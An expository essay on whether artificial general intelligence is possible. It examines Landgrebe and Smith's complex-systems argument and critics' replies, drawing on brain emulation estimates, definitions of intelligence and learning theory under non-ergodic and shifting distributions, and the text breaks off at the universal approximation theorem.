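# Whether Intelligence Can Be Modelled Mathematically, and Whether Technology Can Get Past Thermodynamic Limits

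## Two questions about limits, and the terms they need

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that would cope with the world at least about as well as humans do. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could ever build one, and the debate involves two questions. Can mathematics describe intelligence well enough for engineers to build it, and do the laws of physics rule out the machines needed to run it? Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, answer no to the first question in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They hold that a brain, like the weather, is a complex system, and that nobody will ever have a mathematical model of such a system good enough to build from. They add that technology evolves only within the laws of thermodynamics. Critics reply that Landgrebe and Smith have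 shown only that nobody yet knows how to do it.

The two questions are separate, although the remark about thermodynamics makes them sound like one. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a short program could in principle find perfect play by following every line to its end. Nobody has solved chess, because there are far too many lines. The model is complete, but the computing power is missing. The reverse is true of a letter that burned before anyone read it. Printing it again would be easy, but a faster printer would not help because nobody knows what the letter said.

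A mind could be like the chess problem or like the letter. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that running a biologically detailed model of a human brain at the brain's own speed would need an exascale computer, one that performs at least 10^18 operations a second. A few such machines exist, though memory and the links between processors would still be bottlenecks, so on this account the hardware is a hard but familiar problem. To know what to run on it, engineers would need cell-by-cell recordings of a living human brain, which the researchers expect will probably stay out of reach permanently, for physical and ethical reasons.

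Careful writers on both sides keep the two questions separate. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the study that set the agenda for copying brains into software, point out that a brain might be computable in theory but infeasible to compute in practice. A proof that brains are computable would therefore not show that anyone could afford the electricity to emulate one. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, write that their argument concerns the availability of models and has nothing to do with speed or hardware, so cheaper chips would not answer it.

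### Model, simulation, emulation

A mathematical model is a set of equations or rules that predicts some or all of a system's behaviour from a description of the system. For example, a dropped stone falls ½*gt*² metres in *t* seconds, where *g* is about 9.8, so it falls about 4.9 metres in one second and 19.6 in two. This formula ignores air resistance, which has little effect on a stone but makes the prediction badly wrong for a feather.

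Models have to ignore most of the world to be of any use. Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo and one of the main critics of Landgrebe and Barry Smith's book, borrows this point from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). A model only needs to be good enough for its job. Landgrebe and Barry Smith call a model "adequate and synoptic" if it covers the whole system and predicts it accurately enough that any errors make no difference to the task at hand.

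No general formula gives the exact paths of several bodies pulling on one another by gravity. But approximations were adequate for NASA to send a spacecraft to an asteroid 200 million miles away and get samples back to Earth, as the philosopher Jonathan Simon recounts in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024).

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish simulation from emulation, though many writers use the words interchangeably. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces the inner workings that lead to those results, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a program that lets a laptop run the original cartridge code of a 1980s console is an emulation, because it reproduces the steps of the console's processor and memory, though not the currents in the circuits. A remake of the same game, written from scratch to look and play alike,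 is a simulation.

They also give the distinction in symbols. Let a system have a state *x*, receive inputs *I* and produce outputs *O*, so that

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) and *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)).

The function *f* gives the next state and *g* gives what an observer sees. A second system, with its own next-state function *F*, simulates the first if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a fixed tolerance. It emulates the first if *F* is also the same as *f*, apart from a relabelling of the states.

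Zanichelli and colleagues apply this vocabulary to a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will most likely make one up, because the diary holds far less information than the diarist's brain. An emulation of that brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

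Landgrebe and Smith's usage is less clear. Rapaport quotes their definition of an emulation as imitating one entity's behaviour by means of another, which, read literally, is closer to what Sandberg and Bostrom call a simulation. Rapaport nonetheless takes them to mean the detailed kind, and their talk of emulating "the human neurocognitive system" supports that reading. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith also describe a weather forecast as a partial emulation of the weather. Wherever they use the word, it helps to check how much inner detail their point requires.

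### Phase space and AGI

The phase space of a system is the space of all the states it can be in, with one dimension for each variable. A pendulum that swings in a plane needs only two variables, its angle and its angular velocity, so its phase space is a surface that can be drawn on paper. Each point on the surface is one possible state. As the pendulum swings, the point for its current state moves round a closed loop, or spirals in towards rest if there is friction. The same mathematics applies to the sun and eight planets, which need six variables each, three for position and three for velocity, and so have a phase space of 54 dimensions.

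In both examples the list of variables stays fixed. Simon notes that this holds for any set number of bodies under gravity but fails for open systems, which keep exchanging parts with their surroundings. In a stock market, for example, firms list and delist and traders invent new kinds of contract, so any list of variables soon goes out of date. Landgrebe and Smith place board games among the simpler cases, and describe Go as a confined setting with a low-dimensional phase space. A Go board always has 361 points, each of them empty, black or white.

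Landgrebe and Smith define AGI as an AI whose intelligence equals or exceeds that of human beings, *or* that can cope with the problems of the human world about as adequately as humans do. Under the second condition, a machine qualifies by how well it copes, regardless of how it works internally. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading Go players in 2016, meets neither condition because it only plays Go. A system that could run a village shop for a year would be a fair candidate, provided it could also deal with a flooded cellar, a supplier who lies about a delivery and a customer who has come in mainly to talk.

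### Four senses of "impossible"

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish mathematical, physical and technical impossibility. Their technical kind is broad, so it helps to divide it into what nobody knows how to do and what would take more resources than anyone has, which gives four senses of impossibility.

Some things are impossible because they contradict logic or mathematics. The standard example is solving the halting problem, which means deciding, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose someone had a program H that always gave the right answer. One could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, running for ever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs for ever". H would be wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. A faster computer would not change this. As Rapaport remarks, people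 can still decide whether some programs stop, and the proof rules out only a single method that works for all of them.

Other things are impossible because they would break a physical law. A perpetual motion machine would do work forever with no supply of energy, which the conservation of energy forbids. Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to such a machine, but when they define physical impossibility they use another example, the physicist Edward Purcell's "scallop theorem" of 1977, and overstate it. They say that no swimmer of any type can move forward in a very viscous fluid. Purcell's theorem rules out only strokes that look the same in reverse, like a scallop opening and closing its single hinge. Water is effectively very viscous for bacteria, and they swim through it by turning a corkscrew-shaped tail. The error doesn't harm their main argument, but it shows why a limit needs to be worded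 exactly.

Something can also be impossible only given present knowledge. Landgrebe and Smith's example is controlled nuclear fusion with a positive energy output, which they call impossible given today's technology, so the claim may stop being true as technology changes. In December 2022, a few months after their book came out, the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy from a pellet of fuel than its lasers had delivered to it, though still far less than the lasers had drawn from the grid.

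Finally, some things are too expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that tracing one neuron and its connections cost about $16,500 for the worm *C. elegans*, the first animal to have a complete wiring diagram, and roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, tracing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and the true figure would probably be higher because mammalian neurons are large and tangled. Scanning a whole human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. This would break no physical law, but nobody has the money for it or would spend that much on it.

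*Principled* limits come from logic and physical law, and no engineering could remove them. Limits that come from ignorance or cost are *technical*, meaning that they could be removed with more skill, data, money or engineering. Landgrebe and Smith may well be right, though, that some technically impossible things might remain so for all time.

A technical limit can look like a principled one to the people facing it. In the 1920s the English physiologist Edgar Adrian wanted to record the electrical activity of a single neuron. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, most scientists at the time believed that nerve signals were too fast and too small to measure. Adrian recorded the pulses of a single sensory nerve fibre with a primitive amplifier and an electrode thinner than a human hair. He described the work in *The Basis of Sensation* in 1928 and won a Nobel Prize for it in 1932. The limit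 had come from the amplifiers rather than the nerves. Neuroscientists can now follow up to a million cells at once, though only at about one reading a second.

By contrast, engines have improved enormously since the eighteenth century without coming any nearer to perpetual motion. One could have told the two cases apart in advance, at least roughly, because the ban on perpetual motion rested on a law that physicists had tested in every way they could think of, while the doubts about Adrian's experiment rested on a judgement about instruments that was sensible on the evidence of the day. A claim that a limit is principled should therefore come with a law or a proof. Landgrebe and Smith say that their limit is a mathematical impossibility of the same kind as the halting problem, and Rapaport disputes this.

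### The debate from 1972 to 2026

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972 as a critique of the AI of the time, which worked by explicit logical rules. Dreyfus held that human thinking mostly does not follow such rules. Landgrebe and Smith agree with Dreyfus, but they wanted to base the case on the mathematics of complex systems, where Dreyfus had drawn on the philosophy of Martin Heidegger. Their early attempt, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), dealt only with human dialogue. In their book, published in August 2022 with a 2023 copyright date, they go much further and claim that no machine will ever match the general cognitive performance of even a crow.

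OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later, before the book received its first full round of criticism. *In Our Own Image* (Hastings, 2024) introduces that round, a symposium in the journal *Cosmos + Taxis* in which Rapaport, Simon and others respond to the book and Landgrebe and Smith answer them. The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) adds a chapter on the status of physics and keeps the same core argument. The paper of 9 October 2026 rejects two replies that had gained support in the meantime, one based on the computability of physical systems and the other on the rising scores of AI systems on standard tests.

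## The argument that intelligence cannot be modelled mathematically

In the foreword to their book, Landgrebe and Smith give a somewhat simplified version of their argument as a short chain of premises, reworded below.

- A1. An AGI would have to be at least about as intelligent as a human being.
- A2. The only way to engineer such a thing is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
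- B1. To emulate a system's behaviour in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts that behaviour.
- B2. Nobody can build a model of this kind for a complex system.
- B3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- B4. So nobody can emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
- C. So AGI is impossible.

The argument is valid, because B4 follows from the three B premises above it, and the conclusion follows from B4 together with A1 and A2. A critic therefore has to reject at least one of A1, A2, B1, B2 and B3.

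A1 comes from the definition of AGI, which makes it look harmless, but it mentions only intelligence. The definition also includes a machine that merely copes with the human world about as well as people do. The argument applies to such a machine only if coping that well counts as having the intelligence A1 describes.

For the argument to work, A2 must rule out every route to AGI except copying the brain. If a program trained on text, a robot that learns from rewards or some method nobody has thought of could reach AGI without copying the brain, AGI would be possible even if all the B premises were true. According to B1, engineers cannot reproduce a system they cannot predict. Critics dispute both A2 and B1, mostly because they think a machine could be intelligent without copying or predicting any brain.

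The argument depends most on B2, which has to hold for all the mathematics anyone will ever invent. Landgrebe and Smith defend it by going through the known kinds of model, from neural networks to models of evolution and entropy, and explaining why each fails. They are confident that the same reasons will apply to any new kind. A survey of existing methods cannot establish that by itself, so they also need a general reason why complex systems cannot be modelled mathematically. They then have to show, in B3, that this reason applies to brains.

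Landgrebe and Smith also conclude that if AGI is impossible, there will be no Singularity, the predicted runaway process in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. A machine that started this process would at first need people's help, so it would have to persuade them to pursue a series of very complex goals. Landgrebe and Smith think only an AGI could do this.

### Logic systems and complex systems

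They use "logic system" for the kind of system that mathematics handles well. Explicit equations predict its behaviour almost exactly, with errors about as large as those in the measurements.

A steam engine is one of their examples. Its pistons repeat the same cycle of positions, its set of parts stays the same, and the driver can control the locomotive's speed through the boiler pressure. It also works in much the same way wherever it has fuel, water and track.

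The solar system is another example, if one considers only gravity. Newton's equations for the sun and the earth alone give the earth's orbit almost exactly, because the other planets alter it only slightly. Landgrebe and Smith remark that the planets would orbit just as they do now if the whole solar system were a few light weeks nearer to Alpha Centauri, which is 4.37 light years away.

Their contrasting case is a group of children in a school playground. The children may play tag for ten minutes, and someone watching could start to work out who tends to chase whom. Then one of them finds a dead bird and the game stops. A year's records of tag would contain no variable for the bird. Patterns form in a playground, but they can break up at any moment for reasons nobody could list in advance.

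Landgrebe and Smith's distinction between complex systems and logic systems does not depend on the number of parts, and they complain that writers on AI often confuse complex systems with complicated ones. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, but they class it as a logic system because it is an explicit calculation that a computer carries out step by step.

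Whether they call something a logic system or a complex system also depends on which behaviour one is interested in. A steam engine is a logic system when viewed as a machine for pulling trains, but a complex system if one wants to follow the heat and the boiling water in its boiler. They count a nuclear reactor as a logic system until it gets out of control.

This makes B3 harder to establish than it first appears. Engineers built good locomotives without being able to track the bubbles in the boiler. Some brain activity may matter as little to thinking as those bubbles do to pulling a train. Rapaport accepts for the sake of argument that the brain is a complex system, but says the question is whether *cognition* is one, or has to be.

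### The seven properties

Landgrebe and Smith list seven properties of complex systems. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, gives a compact account of them.

*Evolutionary character* means that the system gains and loses elements, and that new kinds of element and interaction appear. In a language, for example, speakers coin words, drop others, and give old words new uses, as when "text" became a verb.

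In *element-dependent interactions*, the outcome depends on what kind of thing each element is. Gravity is not element-dependent, because a ton of feathers pulls as hard as a ton of lead. Simon contrasts gravity with phosphorylation, a reaction that cells use to switch proteins on and off. An enzyme called a kinase takes a phosphate group from ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, and attaches it to a protein. The kinase, the ATP and the protein have different roles and cannot swap them.

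*Force overlay* means that all four basic forces of physics act together: gravity, electromagnetism and the strong and weak nuclear forces. Rapaport quotes Landgrebe and Smith as writing that "we have no idea how this happens". In the sun, for example, gravity squeezes the matter, the nuclear forces govern fusion and electromagnetism carries the energy out as light. Yet physicists' models of the sun's interior agree with measurements of its vibrations to within about one per cent. The overlay matters less in a brain, because chemistry and nerve signals are both electromagnetic and the other forces form a nearly constant background.

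A system is *non-ergodic* if averaging over all the states it could be in does not predict how it will behave over time. For example, more than a tenth of the world's people are native speakers of Mandarin, but a person born and raised in Lisbon will not spend a tenth of their life as one.

*Drivenness* means that a supply of energy keeps the system from settling down. Water in a pan keeps churning over a flame. When the flame goes out, the water cools to room temperature and comes to rest. The brain depends so closely on its oxygen supply that people lose consciousness within about ten seconds if blood stops flowing to it.

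*Context dependence* means that a system's surroundings change how its elements behave, and even which states it can enter. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a housefly caught behind a window pane, flying erratically because it cannot adapt to glass.

*Chaos* means that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. An error too small to notice in today's temperature readings can spoil a weather forecast for three weeks from now.

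### One property or all seven

Landgrebe and Smith hold that a logic system has none of these properties and that any one of them is enough to make a system complex. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, puts this rule to the test. Take two light rods of equal length *l* with equal weights at their ends, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the angles that the rods make with the vertical. Without friction, the motion obeys

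2θ₁″ + θ₂″ cos(θ₁ − θ₂) + (θ₂′)² sin(θ₁ − θ₂) + 2(*g*/*l*) sin θ₁ = 0

θ₂″ + θ₁″ cos(θ₁ − θ₂) − (θ₁′)² sin(θ₁ − θ₂) + (*g*/*l*) sin θ₂ = 0,

where one dash marks a velocity and two dashes an acceleration. The phase space has four dimensions, two angles and two angular velocities, and it never changes. Nothing drives the system and its parts stay the same. But large swings are chaotic, so two double pendulums released from almost the same position soon move quite differently.

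By the one-property rule, a double pendulum is a complex system, so B2 implies that nobody can build an adequate model of it. Yet the two equations above are adequate for many purposes. They can't be used to predict a particular pendulum's position after a few minutes, because nobody can measure its starting position exactly. But a computer that solves them will produce the same kind of swings as a real pendulum, which is all an engineer would need for a virtual one. The steam engine is also a problem for the rule, because the fire that drives it gives it one of the seven properties. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that the fire makes only the boiler complex. But then having one of the properties is not enough to show that a system can't be modelled, and they have to show in each case that the property prevents an adequate model of the behaviour that matters.

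Simon reserves the term "fully complex" for systems with all seven properties. On this reading, the double pendulum is no longer a counterexample to B2, but B3 becomes harder to defend because the brain must now have every property on the list. Simon doubts that it does. Researchers disagree about how much chaos there is in a healthy brain, and some think the brain stays close to the border between order and chaos.

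Simon also argues that programmers can already build systems with these properties. One example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. These rules produce patterns that travel, collide and build other patterns, and Simon thinks such a world may be fully complex if one judges it from the inside. Another of Simon's examples is a neural network in training. Its parameters keep changing and often get stuck in one region of their phase space, which makes the process non-ergodic.

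Landgrebe and Smith reply that these programs only imitate some of the output of complex systems. They compare the programs to Penrose tilings, patterns that never repeat exactly although simple rules generate them. The reply is partly convincing for the Game of Life, where the cells and the rules are fixed and only the patterns evolve. But one could also describe a brain as atoms that follow fixed laws while the patterns they form change. If new patterns are enough to make a brain complex, Landgrebe and Smith need a further reason why they are not enough in a computer.

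Rapaport raises a different problem, which is that the argument may be circular. At one point in the book, Landgrebe and Smith describe complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough to make predictions technology can rely on. If that is what "complex" means, B2 is true by definition, and B3 assumes that nobody can model the brain. The list of properties can avoid this circularity, because researchers can check whether a system has them without first deciding whether a model is possible. The argument still depends on showing that the properties rule a model out.

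Landgrebe and Smith rely here on a textbook by Stefan Thurner, Peter Klimek and Rudolf Hanel, *Introduction to the Theory of Complex Systems* (2018). Rapaport points out that Thurner, Klimek and Hanel reject the view that complex systems will never be understood, and call such systems "algorithmic". Landgrebe and Smith reply that the word refers there to lawful natural processes, not computer programs, and that nobody can work out the laws. They may be right about the word, but the textbook is still an odd authority for the claim that these systems are beyond mathematics. However, understanding a system in general is easier than predicting it well enough to build one.

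### What Landgrebe and Smith concede

Landgrebe and Smith's position is narrower than the title of their book suggests. They call their view "nomological monism" and describe it as a version of strict materialism. They do not believe in a soul or any other non-physical ingredient of the mind, so evidence that the brain obeys the laws of physics does not count against them. They claim that nobody can get both the right equations for a brain's behaviour and an exact description of its starting state. They do not claim that the behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had both.

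Landgrebe and Smith also accept that partial models of complex systems work, and give the example of language models, which capture most of a language's syntax. In biology, they allow exceptions for some features of infectious diseases, single-gene diseases and antibiotic action. B2 is therefore a claim about models that are both adequate and synoptic, and the dispute is over how much of a brain a model must cover for a machine based on it to do what people do.

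They call themselves "fervent optimists" about narrow AI. Landgrebe's company has sold AI systems that handle insurance claims and medical bills since 2013, and in the book they call AlphaGo's play a stunning achievement. They add in their 2026 paper that language models are very effective at writing software if people review the output carefully. They also admit that flaws in AI tests do not prove their thesis, because a bad test of an ability is not evidence that the ability is missing.

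### Which intelligence?

What would refute the argument depends on what one means by intelligence. Many AI researchers use a definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, which scores an agent by the rewards it can earn across many environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

Here π is the agent, and *V*(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in the environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the environment. An environment that takes a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent scores well by doing well in many environments, and the simple ones count most. No program can compute *K* in general, so the formula is an ideal rather than a test anyone could run in full.

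Landgrebe and Smith think that Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't capture even the intelligence of insects. They argue that a fixed environment μ cannot describe a predator following its prey through changing surroundings, and that a sum of step-by-step rewards cannot reproduce what a fruit fly experiences. Their point about the predator is weak, because Legg and Hutter let the environment respond to everything the agent has done so far, so the prey can dodge and the scenery can change. Their point about rewards is stronger, at least in practice, because nobody knows how to write down the rewards of a fly's life in a form that could train a machine. But a definition can be correct even if it isn't useful for training.

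In an earlier version of their argument, Landgrebe and Smith preferred a standard from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Writing in 1991, Brooks wanted machines that could move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to stay alive and reproduce. Ants meet this standard, unlike chess programs. Landgrebe and Smith argued that engineers cannot build a machine that meets even this standard, though they agreed that a machine as intelligent as an ant, with goals people could set, would be very useful.

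They now regard a definition by the German philosopher Max Scheler as the best available. According to Scheler, an animal behaves intelligently if it responds suddenly and aptly to a situation that is new both to it and to its species, without trial and error and regardless of how often it has tried before. Scheler was writing in the 1920s and drew on the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's experiments with chimpanzees. In the most famous one, a chimpanzee called Sultan fitted two sticks together to reach a banana that was too far away for either stick alone. Sultan had failed with single sticks for about an hour and then found the solution while playing with them, so it is hard to say how much trial and error was involved.

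Suppose a program proves a theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove for fifty years. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, this counts in the program's favour because it does well in one more kind of environment. Under Brooks's, it counts for nothing because the program does not move around or keep itself alive. Under Scheler's, it is debatable, because the problem was new but the program may have tried thousands of dead ends first, as mathematicians do. A robot that operated in a garden for years, finding its own power and avoiding hazards, would satisfy most of Brooks's standard without doing anything Scheler would call intelligent.

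Landgrebe and Smith say that AlphaGo falls short of Scheler's definition because it cannot solve kinds of problems it has not met before. For the same reason, they predict that machines will fail on sequences of words, or parts of words, that were absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is wrong, since most thirty-word sentences have never been written before and language models deal with new ones all the time. Landgrebe and Smith must mean situations that are new in kind, but they do not say how different a situation has to be to count as new.

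Their definition of AGI is broader than Scheler's definition of intelligence because it requires only coping. People cope with much of the world by trying things until something works. A machine that did the same could qualify as an AGI without being intelligent in Scheler's sense, and it would then be a counterexample to both A1 and the conclusion.

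## Learning from a world whose statistics change

The argument in the 2026 paper depends more on non-ergodicity than on any of the other six properties. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a trained model is reliable only if the future follows the same statistics as the past, and that human behaviour never meets this condition because it is non-ergodic. Whether they are right depends on exactly which assumptions are built into a model's training.

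### How a model learns from samples

Suppose an engineer wants a program that separates spam from other email. The engineer collects *n* old emails *x*₁, ..., *x*ₙ with their correct labels *y*₁, ..., *y*ₙ, and looks for the rule *f* that makes the fewest mistakes on them. The average mistake on these samples is the rule's *empirical risk*:

R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where the loss ℓ is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. But the engineer cares about emails that have not arrived yet, and therefore about the *true risk*, which is the expected loss on a new email:

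R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)], where (*x*, *y*) follows the distribution D.

The distribution D assigns a probability to every possible pair of email and label. Language models learn in much the same way, with a stretch of text as *x* and the next word or part of a word as *y*.

If the samples are independent draws from D, a standard result connects the two risks. Let *M* be the number of rules the engineer is choosing from. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of them satisfies

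|R̂(*f*) − R(*f*)| ≤ √((ln *M* + ln(2/δ)) / 2*n*).

If the rules are all those that fit into 1,000 bits of code, so that *M* is 2^1000, a million emails are enough to be 99 per cent sure that the two risks differ by less than two percentage points for every rule. The formula does not depend on the number of possible emails. The bound is much too loose for a network with billions of parameters, so developers test such networks on data they kept out of training. That test also assumes that future data will come from D.

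A spam filter often faces different emails from the ones it was trained on, because spammers reword their messages once filters start to catch them. This change from the training distribution, D₀, to a new one, D₁, is called distribution shift. If no event differs in probability by more than *d* between D₀ and D₁, the filter's true error rate rises by at most *d*, so a filter with a 2 per cent error rate under D₀ will be wrong at most 7 per cent of the time after a shift of 0.05. After a large shift there is no useful guarantee, but the filter may still work well if the new emails differ from the old ones only in ways that its rule ignores.

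Landgrebe and Smith write the shift as D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀, meaning roughly that the model will meet cases in use that weren't in the training distribution. They say this always holds for human intelligence and its surroundings because both are non-ergodic. But a model can lose its guarantee without failing, as the spam filter shows, and a process can be non-ergodic without any shift.

### A coin picked once and tossed for ever

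In an ergodic process, one long run has the same average as all possible runs taken together. A process is stationary if its statistics do not change over time, so any pattern is as likely next year as it is today.

A box holds two coins. One lands heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it forever. Before the pick, the probability of heads is 0.5 on every toss, and the probability of any pattern of heads and tails is the same wherever in the run it starts, so the process is stationary. But it is not ergodic, because the share of heads in a single run settles at 0.9 or 0.1, not 0.5.

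This causes a forecaster little trouble. Suppose the first ten tosses give nine heads. The probability of that sequence is 0.9⁹ × 0.1 with the first coin and 0.1⁹ × 0.9 with the second, so the odds favour the first by 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1. From then on, the forecaster can assign heads a probability of 0.9, which is the best forecast anyone could make.

Language models do the same kind of thing with text. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from artificial sources, some of them non-ergodic. They calculated in advance how uncertain a perfect predictor would be after each symbol. For the two coins, this uncertainty starts at 1 bit, falls to 0.68 after one toss and approaches 0.47, the randomness left once the coin is known. During training,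 the networks' errors converged to the calculated curves. In another example, a model has to work out from the opening of a text whether it is about Harry Potter or Willy Wonka. The researchers argue that this ability to adapt within a text is so rich because the training data is non-ergodic. Their results cover only sources in the training mixture, not new kinds of source.

Distribution shift can also occur between two ergodic processes. A program that learned to read X-rays in one hospital may do badly in another with older patients, even if the stream of patients at each hospital is ergodic.

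A better version of the argument is that a learner who has seen only one run of a non-ergodic process may be badly wrong about the next. Someone who has spent a year tossing the 0.9 coin, and has never heard of the other, will expect heads from whichever coin comes out of the box next. The internet holds traces of many millions of human lives, so a language model's training data covers many runs of a life but only one run of human history. This is some reason to distrust the model's forecasts of what a society will do in unprecedented circumstances, though historians have the same problem.

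### Peters's gamble

Landgrebe and Smith take their example of non-ergodicity from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is 1.05, so the average wealth of all players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the wealth of a player who wins half the time shrinks by about 5 per cent a round.

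Players who start with $100 have an average of about $13,000 after 100 rounds, but the median player has 52 cents. Only about one player in seven has made money. A few extremely lucky players hold nearly all the wealth, which pulls up the average.

The gamble is non-ergodic, but it is easy to model using the logarithm of wealth. A win adds 0.405 to the logarithm and a loss subtracts 0.511. These steps are independent and have the same distribution in every round, so one can calculate the exact probability of any fortune after any number of rounds. The average step is −0.053, which is the growth rate per round that every player approaches in the long run.

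Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this and reply that the simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. They are right that nobody has found a trick like the logarithm for a stock market or a marriage. But the gamble shows that a process can be non-ergodic and still be modelled mathematically. If stock markets and marriages cannot be modelled, there must be another reason, and the obvious candidate is that their rules keep changing.

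### Forecasts that assume no distribution

Some results in learning theory hold even when the world's statistics change. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) describes a setting in which a forecaster combines the predictions of *N* experts, which may be people, programs or fixed rules, into a single prediction each round. The outcome then determines a loss between 0 and 1 for the forecaster and for each expert. *Regret* is the forecaster's total loss minus that of the best expert, which can be identified only at the end.

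A good way to combine the predictions is to take a weighted average in which expert *i* has the weight e^(−η*L*ᵢ), where *L*ᵢ is the expert's total loss so far and η is a small positive number. An expert who keeps making mistakes soon has very little influence. The method works for any measure of loss, such as absolute error, under which the loss of an average of predictions is no greater than the average of their losses.

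The proof follows the sum of the weights, *W*, which starts at *N*. After *T* rounds, *W* is at least e^(−η*L*\*), where *L*\* is the best expert's total loss, because that expert's weight is part of the sum. In each round, ln *W* changes by at most −η times the forecaster's loss, plus η²/8. Adding up the rounds and rearranging gives

regret ≤ (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8,

and the choice η = √(8 ln *N* / *T*) turns this into

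regret ≤ √((*T*/2) ln *N*).

With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most √(5,000 × 6.91), or about 186, which is less than 0.02 per round. A million experts would raise the bound only to about 263. The proof does not assume that outcomes follow a probability distribution, so the bound holds even if an opponent chooses every outcome to mislead the forecaster.

The bound does not guarantee good forecasts. If the best of the 1,000 experts loses 0.5 a round, as one could by answering every yes-or-no question with "fifty-fifty", that expert's total is 5,000 and the forecaster's may be as high as 5,186. Landgrebe and Smith could say that we are in this situation with complex systems because every available model of them is bad, and the bound cannot refute that. But it does show that a forecaster can do nearly as well as the best available model without knowing in advance which one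 that is, however the statistics change.

The best expert in January may be a poor one by June. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) gives regret bounds for a forecaster compared with a sequence of experts that switches *C* times over *T* rounds. If *C* is known in advance, the bound grows roughly with √((*C* + 1)*T*), apart from logarithmic factors. It is still useful with a few dozen switches in 10,000 rounds, but if a different expert is best in almost every round, it is too large to be useful.

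### How fast new situations arrive

Regret bounds compare a learner with the experts it has. Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, asked instead when a learner can bring its average error down to zero. The inputs may come from any random process, stationary or not. An unknown but fixed function determines the correct answer for each input, and the learner should succeed whatever that function is.

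Suppose the learner stops receiving correct answers after its training. Hanneke proved that it can still succeed exactly when the process meets the following condition. However the space of inputs is divided into a finite or infinite list of regions, the share of later inputs that fall into regions that contained no training inputs must shrink to zero as training gets longer. All stationary processes meet this condition, including non-ergodic ones like the two coins, and so do some processes whose long-run frequencies never converge.

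Hanneke also found that it helps for a method to keep learning while in use. One method succeeds whenever any method can, provided that it keeps adjusting to new inputs, even without being told the answers. No method that stops adjusting after training can succeed in all those cases when the inputs are, for example, real numbers.

A learner that is told the correct answer after every guess can cope with still more kinds of process. *Universal Online Learning* (Blanchard, 2022) showed that these are the processes for which the number of regions visited in the first *T* steps grows more slowly than *T*, again for every way of dividing up the inputs. This result solved two problems for which Hanneke had offered prizes of $5,000 and $1,000. Blanchard's simple method finds the most similar past case and repeats its answer, but deletes a past case once it has been used twice.

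Suppose that the number of kinds of situation a learner has met grows with the square root of time, reaching 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million. New kinds never stop appearing, so no list drawn up in advance could be complete. Novelty at this rate does not prevent learning. But if one situation in ten always belongs to a new kind, no method can learn every possible function. This limit follows from mathematics and applies to people as well as machines. Both can get around it only by starting with good assumptions about which functions are likely, which animals presumably inherit.

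These theorems are far from a practical guarantee. They concern the limit of infinite time, so a learner could satisfy them and still make mistakes for a million years. They also assume that the function giving the correct answers stays the same and is free of noise. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) describes later research on noisy answers. Hanneke also proved that when there are infinitely many possible inputs, no statistical test can reliably determine from data whether a process allows this kind of learning. So neither Landgrebe and Smith nor their critics can settle the matter by testing records of human behaviour.

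### What a neural network can represent

Defenders of neural networks often appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. It concerns networks of the form

*g*(*x*) = *C* · σ(*Ax* + *b*).

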